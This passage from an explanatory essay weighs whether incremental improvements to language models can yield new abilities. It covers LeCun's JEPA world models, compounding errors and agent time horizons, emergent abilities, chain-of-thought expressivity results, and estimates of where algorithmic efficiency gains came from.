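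Whether a task is easy to check does not fully describe the obstacle. Anyone can see whether a robot has cleared the table, but the robot would break a lot of plates if it practiced a million times. A business strategy is slow both to try and to check. Better simulators might help the robot, while the strategist would need better judges, so progress on one problem might not help with the other.

A computer can check a finished mathematical proof, but no program can tell whether a half-finished idea is worth pursuing. Models have evidently learned to judge this to some extent, since they could hardly have found long proofs otherwise. Ruthenis doubted that faster checking of conjectures would transform even mathematics, and wrote that if models did solve mathematics, the rest of the essay's predictions might be wrong too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard and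 wants AI to come up with important conjectures of its own.

The recent proofs can't show how far reasoning training carries over to other kinds of work, because checking works best in mathematics. The evidence on this claim is probably the least clear of the five. A good test would be a task that developers had neither trained a model on nor built a checker for, with experts judging the results without knowing who produced them.

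### LeCun's alternative

LeCun's proposed replacement is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding, or representation, is the list of numbers a network produces from an input. A JEPA predicts the representation of what is missing or comes next, whereas a video generator has to predict every pixel. It can therefore leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree, and predict more useful things, such as the path of a moving ball.

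Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the best-known example, which LeCun helped build at Meta. They trained it in two stages. In the first, an encoder network watched more than a million hours of internet video with patches removed, and a second network, the predictor, had to fill in the representation of the missing patches. In simplified notation, training makes this difference as small as possible:

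| P(E(x)) − E′(y) |

Here x is the clip with the gaps, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and E′ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every video the same representation, but that representation would be useless. Taking the targets from E′, which the training signal does not adjust directly, helps to prevent this.

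This first stage taught the network how scenes tend to change but not what a robot's actions do. In the second stage, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of people steering a robot arm. The predictor learned to produce the representation of the next frame from that of the current frame, the arm's position and the arm's next movement.

To plan, the system needs a photograph of the desired result. It encodes the photograph and the current camera image, samples hundreds of possible movements and predicts the result of each. It then samples new movements similar to those whose predicted results came closest to the goal, and repeats this several times. The arm carries out the best movement, the camera takes another picture, and the process starts over. Nobody gives the system a reward or trains it on the particular task.

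The team tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. It always moved the arm to the given place. It picked up a cup and put it in the right spot in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model that imitates human demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. A planner based on Cosmos, a video generator, was compared with V-JEPA 2 in only one of the laboratories, where it failed at both tasks and took four minutes for each movement, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. This is decent evidence for LeCun's view that predicting representations suits planning better than predicting pixels. However, the samples were small, and the team had to adapt Cosmos to a task that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried it on before.

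The planning was also modest. In the comparison with Cosmos, the system looked only one movement ahead. To have it pick up and place an object, people had to supply two intermediate photographs, one of the arm holding the object and one of the object near its destination, which amounts to giving it an outline of the plan. Assran and colleagues explain that as sequences get longer, prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. They also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well.

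LeCun's newer work addresses longer plans. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration that includes his company AMI Labs, stacks several world models, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below and uses its own representation. The top level plans a rough route, and its first predicted state becomes the goal for the next level down. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18% of trials with one level and 73% with three, while using less computing power to plan. The higher levels kept track of where the robot was but not of the position of its legs, which is what LeCun would hope for. Adding a fourth level reduced success to 63%, and in a block-pushing task even a third level made results worse, probably because the recordings were too short.

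One result in the paper complicates the idea behind JEPAs by showing that the predictable parts of a scene are not always the ones that matter. When Zhang and colleagues trained on robot videos from many different rooms, the network learned to represent the room, which was easy to predict, and left out the arm. Its planning score was zero until they added a training term that made it infer the action linking one moment to the next. With that term, two levels did better than one, but the team measured this by comparing planned movements with recorded human ones and has yet to test the method on a physical robot.

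*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a further gain from training a JEPA to propose actions as well as predict their results. The model succeeded on 89.7% of tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and on 46.2% of long tasks, compared with 10.9%. At copying demonstrations, including on physical robots, it was only competitive with established methods.

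It is also an open question whether JEPA can handle uncertainty, which was LeCun's own objection to predicting video. A standard JEPA can ignore a fluttering leaf, but it makes a single prediction, so it cannot express both possibilities when a car ahead might turn left or right. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a version that predicts probabilities, which researchers had so far studied only in theory and in toy experiments.

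AMI Labs has published research but no product. Its co-founder Michael Rabbat said at a conference panel in September 2026 that the company was still in a research phase and had no products or dates to announce, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. LeCun said in his lecture at Brown that, at best, people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. The published results show rapid improvement on small robotic and simulated tasks, but they don't yet show whether a JEPA could do what language models already do well.

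This alternative is also less of a break from language models than LeCun's rhetoric suggests. V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both transformers. The same team connected the encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos, and hopes to let people state goals in words. Sutton's objections to language models would also apply to V-JEPA 2, which learns mainly by watching, receives no reward and stops learning before anyone uses it.

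### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Critics of AI made a general version of this argument long before language models existed. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, warned against assuming that a promising first step puts a field on a continuous path to its goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the idea as the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

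Bar-Hillel's case shows that the argument can be right about a method without proving that computers can't do the task. In 1960 he considered the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a child looking for a toy box. A translator has to know that boxes don't fit into writing pens to see that "pen" means a playpen. Bar-Hillel thought no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to work this out. He was right that the rule-based systems of the time were not the first steps towards good translation, which eventually came from neural networks. But he was wrong about what computers could do, since language models now handle the sentence easily.

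The comparison with climbing a tree to reach the moon also assumes what it is supposed to prove. We know how tall trees are and how far away the moon is, but nobody knows how far language models can improve or how far they would need to, so we can't tell from their progress so far whether they will get there.

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis argues that if language models contained any seed of real autonomy, a simple program that ran one in a loop would have brought it out in early 2023. Developers instead needed ever more elaborate tools and training, which suggests that there was nothing to bring out. But developers would also have to keep adding tools and training if they were building autonomy step by step. The need for these additions shows that a model lacks an ability on its own, but leaves open whether the model and the additions together can have it.

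A better test is to track the abilities that critics say language models lack. If models got much better at mathematics for several years but no better at learning on the job or planning in an unfamiliar kitchen, that would suggest that incremental improvements won't produce those abilities. Steady progress in them, especially without much special effort, would suggest that they can. It also matters whether each fix makes the next one easier. Reasoning training worked because pretrained models already solved some hard problems by chance, so in that case one stage did support the next. Finally, someone could give a JEPA and a language-model agent similar data and computing power and compare them on the same physical tasks. A large win for the JEPA would be better evidence against language models than any list of their mistakes.

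The mathematical results partly support the view that incremental improvements can add up to a paradigm shift, but developers worked hard on mathematics and it suits their methods. LeCun's example of robots is partial evidence that language models are on the wrong track, since developers have put much less effort into robots.

### Replacement or addition

Critics of language models often cite one another as allies, but they disagree about what AI researchers should build next. LeCun and Sutton want systems centred on something other than a language model, while Marcus's hybrid and Ruthenis's "slight tweak" could both keep one.

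Hassabis is closer to the people who expect additions to language models. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) groups him with LeCun because he said in January 2026 that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI. But Hassabis thought that one or two more breakthroughs might be enough, and gave even odds of AGI within the decade. The gaps he listed, none of which requires abandoning language models, included learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

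Marcus also counts Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as support, because Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. In the same interview, Karpathy named missing pieces such as continual learning and described the problems as difficult but tractable. He was predicting slow progress rather than claiming that the approach had failed.

Sutskever is harder to place. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he went further than his remark about an age of research, saying that models generalise far worse than people and that current methods would keep improving for a while and then peter out without becoming the real thing. He evidently expects a new idea about learning, but he has said too little about it for anyone to judge whether it would replace language models or improve them.

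In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included the views of 475 respondents, most of them academics. 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. That wording doesn't separate more computing power from better methods, so the figure isn't a clear verdict against language models, though people often quote it as one. Hassabis could have given the same answer as LeCun, and so could someone who expected AGI to be a language model with continual learning added. The respondents also answered before AI produced most of its major mathematical results. The survey is good evidence that few researchers in early 2025 believed scale alone would produce AGI, but it doesn't show how many expected something else to replace language models.

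## How a small improvement can produce a new ability

Most improvements to language models are modest, so people who expect these models to lead to AGI need to explain how modest steps can add up to new abilities. This can happen in at least three ways. Small gains in reliability multiply over a long task. A test score can stay near zero while the underlying skill improves, and then rise steeply. A simple change of procedure, such as having a model write out its working, can let it solve problems it could not solve before.

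### Reliability over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the task, the model completes it with probability p^n. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

When errors are rare, this is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

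| Success rate per step | Length completed half the time | Chance of completing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 8% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 95% |

On a test of single steps, raising a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score. But the same improvement takes the model from almost never finishing a 500-step task to finishing it more than half the time.

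LeCun uses the same formula to argue that language models must fail. In his version, each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. Training can reduce e but not eliminate it, he says, so the probability of a correct answer approaches zero as answers get longer. He made this argument on a March 2023 slide whose heading called such models "doomed", and according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he was still using that heading in September 2025.

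Both calculations are correct, but LeCun assumes a fixed error rate as answers get longer, while optimists assume that the error rate falls for answers of a given length. Nobody needs answers of unlimited length, so the practical question is whether error rates fall fast enough for the tasks people care about. Sceptics can fairly reply that halving the error rate is hard and only doubles the length of answer a model can produce with the same reliability.

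### Mistakes that are not independent or final

Taken literally, LeCun's formula is hard to reconcile with what models do. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives the example of a 1% error rate per token, at which a model would get 100 tokens in a row right only 37% of the time. At 2,000 tokens, or roughly three pages, the chance would be about one in 500 million, yet models routinely write coherent documents of that length. The paper argues that errors matter mainly at a few key tokens, citing a finding that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend meaningfully on distant context. This would make the decline much slower, but the chance of success would still fall exponentially with the number of key tokens, so the argument doesn't fully answer LeCun.

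*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a research note on a Stanford website, identifies the argument's two key assumptions: errors are independent, and a model never recovers from one. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

Being able to recover from mistakes changes the result more. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 1% at each step and, once off track, notices and returns with probability 10% at each step. The chance that it is on track levels off at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the task is. This helps only when the mistake can be undone, which is true of a faulty paragraph but not of a sent email.

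Newer models recover from mistakes more often. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that later models adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes a way for developers to build in recovery, in which a model monitors its uncertainty and erases and rewrites doubtful passages before they affect the rest of its reasoning.

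The formula also needs a definition of a correct answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) agrees with LeCun that an early error corrupts the text on which later tokens depend, but counts an output as acceptable if it is close enough to a reference answer. For a program, closeness could be measured by the number of tests it fails. When more outputs count as acceptable, fewer errors make the final answer unacceptable.

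The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much correction matters. A model would have to average no more than one error in about 25 million lines to have an even chance of writing the proof's 17 million lines without a mistake. No model needs to be that accurate, because Lean rejects a faulty step and the model can try again.

### An experiment with running totals

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how models' reliability holds up over a long but very simple task. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models needed no outside knowledge and no plan of their own, so any failure had to be in execution.

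All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance of a mistake would not have reached one half until about turn 69.

To find out why, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, smaller models still became somewhat less accurate, but models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. When some were wrong, all of these models did worse, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suspect that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow a record full of mistakes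 with more mistakes.

Self-conditioning is worse than LeCun's formula assumes, since each error makes the next more likely. But Qwen3 models with reasoning training did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have steered them toward the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Another possible reason is that their earlier reasoning was no longer in their context, so they handled each turn afresh. Deleting the history also helped models without this training, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Increasing model size had not fixed self-conditioning, but a change in post-training did, without a new architecture.

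The team also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the simple formula held here, Claude 4 Sonnet would have been right on about 99.95% of steps and GPT-5 on about 99.99%, a difference that a test of single steps could hardly have detected.

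Real tasks are less tidy than this one, since an agent usually has many possible actions and more than one good plan. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, but they also found self-conditioning in three agent benchmarks that are more realistic.

### Do agents have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to real software tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). METR had recorded how long skilled people took on each of 170 tasks and had estimated each AI agent's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, as measured by how long the task would take a person. Its time horizon would then be a half-life, like that of a radioactive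 atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Under the model, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about one seventieth as long. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, so the ratio of task lengths was about one quarter instead of one third. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that the tasks were chains of steps in which failing any step meant failing the task, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

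People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their failure rate had been constant, they would have succeeded on fewer than 1% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord thought people might be better than models at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the model, after Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. It gives a success rate of exp(−(t/s)^k) on tasks of length t, where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was below 1 for every AI model, at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

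The choice of curve greatly changes the estimate of how long a task an agent can complete reliably. An agent with a 50% time horizon of ten hours would be 99% reliable on tasks of about nine minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only on tasks of about half a minute under a Weibull curve with k at 0.6. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts the 99% length about 20 times higher. Ord concluded that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability, although much useful work requires that reliability.

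The claim that failure rates fall during a task is now in doubt too. Suppose half of all tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 1.9%, so the average is 1%. If every task had a 1% error rate, 0.7% of them would succeed at 500 steps. With the mixture, 30% succeed, nearly all of them easier tasks. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a Weibull curve with k below 1, like those Hamilton found, can arise in this way from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, or even a rising one.

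Repeated attempts at the same task give more evidence about whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant, the agent should succeed twice in a row on a task as often as it succeeds once on a task twice as long. If the rate falls, the longer task should be more than twice as long, and if the rate rises, it should be less than twice as long. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate in METR's data. For the leading models, two successes typically matched one success on a task only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising rate. Mistakes may be compounding, but it could equally be that a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need. The result also depends on how METR obtained the human times, and it disappears in METR's newer data for tasks that METR timed directly.

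So the simple formula explains how a small gain in reliability can let a model complete much longer tasks, but it predicts poorly how much longer they can be.

### Scores that jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the word "emergent" for language models. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero at three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. The paper also applied the term to techniques such as asking a model to reason step by step, which beat asking for a direct answer only once models reached around 100 billion parameters.

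One of their cases is Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers thought the cause might be that the model read text in only one direction, and they suggested training a model of similar size that read in both. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design but used about eight times as much computing power, and it scored above chance. So GPT-3's failure did not prove that language models needed a new design, at least for this test.

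Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Their explanation uses the compounding formula again. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets about 3% of answers right, rising to 17% at 70% per digit and 59% at 90%. But the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. A small test makes the jump look sharper, because a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will probably score zero on a hundred questions.

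Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits in multiplication and addition instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into steady improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures. One requires the exact answer, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest. The researchers also made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable measure.

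Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can disguise gradual gains, but doubted that this explained everything. Later work partly supports that doubt. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two large multiple-choice exams during training. Scores rose sharply once the loss fell below a certain level, even when the researchers measured the probability of the correct option, which can change gradually. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), notes that whether some abilities appear can depend on a training run's random starting point, so an average over many runs looks smoother than any single run. Scoring therefore explains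 some jumps, but probably not all of them.

A smooth measure is useful only if it tracks what people want. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a word-unscrambling task. The partial-credit score that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend improved at first and then levelled off, and it corresponded poorly to how often the model produced the right word. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the question is partly how a score relates to mastery of the task.

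Even a jump that comes entirely from how a test is scored can matter in practice, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, and a proof with one invalid step does not establish its conclusion. Partial credit makes more sense for a draft that somebody will edit. Schaeffer and colleagues give good evidence that people could have foreseen many jumps, but the resulting abilities are still real.

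If a small model gets one answer in a thousand right, then strictly speaking its successor has gained no new type of ability. Those rare correct answers are also useful because reasoning training can reward them.

### Writing out the steps

If a ball is under one of five cups and somebody shuffles the cups hundreds of times, a person can follow the ball by remembering where it is and updating that after each move. A transformer that must answer immediately has a harder problem, because it processes the whole list of moves in parallel, through the same number of layers however long the list is.

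*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) makes this limit precise by showing that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, using gates that can check whether enough of their inputs are on. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ excludes the general version of the cup problem. Under similar assumptions, it also excludes deciding whether one place can be reached from another in a network of one-way streets. A larger model might handle more shuffles, but it would still fail at some length. The paper suggests that any design parallel enough to train at huge scale will probably face similar limits, so replacing the transformer might not remove them.

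Written steps do remove them. After each shuffle, the model can write down where the ball is, and it then needs only that note and the next move to find the new position. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of written steps, relative to the input length n.

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can compute |
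|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with working memory proportional to log n, which is little more |
| About n | At least everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including following the cups |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly P, the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

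Their proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records what changed on the tape. It uses attention to look up the latest change at a given position, which shows what that position now contains. With about n² steps, it can solve the problem of the one-way streets. With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can imitate any Turing machine, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

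The constructions assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how the layers rescale their inputs, and running a large model for n³ steps may take far too much computation. But the result is still the clearest case of a small change producing a change in kind. If the usual conjectures are right, a transformer that writes before it answers can solve classes of problems that it could not solve otherwise, with no change to its architecture or size.

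### What a model can compute and what it learns

The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. For example, a parallel system can in principle add a list of numbers, so the theorems don't rule out a transformer doing it in one pass. But in the experiment with running totals, the large models that had to answer directly could not add more than six numbers.

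*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of small transformers and large language models that answer in a single pass. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more likely to be right than predictions that a task would be easy. One reason is that "easy" predictions often rest on hand-designed weights. For example, some of the theories predict that transformers can compute parity, which means determining whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. In the experiments, however, transformers failed to learn even their training examples for this task.

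Several of the theories also erred in the other direction. They classed it as hard to decide whether a string contains more ones than zeros, because they assumed that attention can look at only one position at a time. Real attention can average over many positions, and the trained transformers learned the task. A proof that transformers cannot do something may therefore apply only to the simplified transformer in the proof.

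There are also some theorems about learning. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that under an idealised version of ordinary training, two-layer transformers learn depth-first search, a standard method of exploring a network, and can apply it to networks they have not seen. The result is encouraging, but it covers one algorithm, and no comparable theorem exists for running a business or doing original research.

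A cheap laptop also has computing power in this formal sense, since it can run any program in P given enough time and memory, but nobody considers it generally intelligent. The theorems refute the claim that transformers are too simple to carry out long chains of reasoning, but most of the critics' arguments are about what a model can learn and from what data.

### When one step is missing

Small improvements can thus produce a change in kind, but each of the three routes requires some existing ability. For example, a model that succeeds 99.9% of the time on each of the first 99 steps of a task, but 10% of the time on the 100th and last, completes the task about 9% of the time. Perfecting the first 99 steps would raise that only to 10%. If the model never succeeds at the last step, it can't complete the task however much the other steps improve.

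The critics' strongest claims are about steps of this kind. Sutton says that language models don't learn on the job, not that they do so with 98% reliability and need 99.9%. If he is right, making models more reliable at other steps won't help, and developers will have to supply the missing ability in some other way. A small addition may be enough, as written steps were, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that one exists.

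A weak ability is often hard to distinguish from a missing one. GPT-3 appeared to lack the ability tested by Word in Context, and models that scored zero in arithmetic appeared to lack that ability until researchers used larger tests. Predicting that a model will gain a particular ability requires evidence about that ability, such as occasional successes or a partial-credit score that is already rising and has tracked full success on similar tasks.

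## Whether past efficiency gains came from many small improvements or a few large ones

Developers have improved language models partly by using more computing power and partly by finding ways to get the same result with less. If these efficiency gains came from many modest changes, that supports the view that the present approach will keep improving, but if they came mostly from one or two new designs, the next big gain may also depend on somebody finding a new design.

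### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the computing power needed to reach the same loss. If a company needs 1,000 chips for a month to reach a certain loss, and a new training method cuts that to 500 chips for a month, the method's gain is 2. If a second method has a gain of 3 and the two don't interfere with each other, their combined gain is 6, and the company needs only about 167 chips.

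*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known estimate of the total efficiency gain. The researchers collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and training data became more effective by a constant percentage each year. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given loss had halved every eight to nine months, which amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Developers increased computing power about a millionfold over the same period, so even by this estimate, the added computing power mattered more than the efficiency gains.

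Ho and colleagues also estimated that the transformer alone brought a gain of between a factor of 3 and a factor of 46, with a median of 7.2. They raised the median to 9.6 in a revised version for the NeurIPS conference. On a logarithmic scale, 7.2 is about a fifth of 22,000. So the transformer looked like the largest in a steady series of advances, worth nearly two years of ordinary progress.

But the method assumed a steady stream of improvements. It could not identify which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain, and it assumed that the transformer reduced loss by the same proportion at every size. Ho and colleagues warned that some innovations might help more at larger scales, and that they had not directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

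### Taking a modern model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments called ablations to test individual improvements. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same loss.

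Most components mattered little. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers before each part of the network processes them instead of afterwards. A better optimiser (the procedure that uses errors to adjust the weights) gave 1.67. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text gave 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula for how strongly a unit responds) gave 1.17. The choice of schedule for the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, made a difference of less than 5%.

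The gains also overlapped. Multiplying all the separate estimates, including one for the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but when the team compared a modern transformer with an LSTM directly, the gain was only 7.9-fold. For four changes made after 2017, multiplication predicts a 3.55-fold gain, and the actual gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues offer the analogy of putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The hybrid might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together, so testing engines this way would overstate the modern engine's advantage.

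The team could not test everything, so they took a gain of about 2-fold from other papers for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. They allowed up to 3-fold for better data and about 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying these gains together with the 7.9-fold gain gives about 76-fold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

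### An advantage that grows with computing power

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. As in the basic formula, the exponent α measures how quickly the loss above the floor shrinks as computing power grows.

| Design | Exponent α |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 |
| Transformer with modern components | 0.093 |

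The improvements made to the transformer after 2017 barely changed the exponent, so they save about the same proportion of computing power at any size. The switch from the LSTM changed it a lot. If C is the computing power spent on the LSTM, setting the losses of the LSTM and the modern transformer equal gives

gain ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, the level the team used for its ablations, to 29 at a loss of 4.4. Extending the fitted curves to the computing budgets of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77.

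A correction to the scaling laws also became more valuable with scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra computing power into larger models. On their formula, a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, and they trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. The mistake wasted little computing power at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but much more as models grew.

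Gundlach and colleagues extended this to a typical large training budget of 2023, about 10^22 operations, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the natural way to divide the credit among them is by their logarithms, which amounts to counting how many doublings each one contributed.

| Change | Gain | Doublings (log₂ of the gain) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
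| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The transformer and the rebalancing together account for 10.3 of the 11.7 doublings, or 88%. "Everything else" consists of the later components and mixture of experts. The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The team thinks this gap could come from better data, better tokenisation, errors in the exponents or a long tail of improvements it didn't count.

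On this account, much of the steady progress that Ho and colleagues measured came from one advance in 2017, whose benefit grew each year as computing budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the effect with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of the series seems to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers. Somebody with a small computing budget would have benefited much less. At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

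### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth of GPT-3's size. Anson Ho, joint first author of the 2024 estimate, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the study is suggestive but no "slam-dunk". The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the headline numbers depend on extrapolating a curve across at least five orders of magnitude, and the pattern might change over that range.

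A small error in an exponent also becomes a large one when extrapolated that far. The team varied the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents up and down by 25%, holding the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The figure of 3,360 is therefore little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. The two large changes accounted for most of the gain in every variant, so their dominance is a safer conclusion than the total.

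The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer, while the transformers had many, although they also tested two layers and found them worse at every size. Tuning is a more serious concern, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They accept that better settings might improve the LSTM's exponent. On the other hand, the experiment may understate the transformers' advantage, because the models read only 128 tokens at a time and transformers may gain more than LSTMs from long texts.

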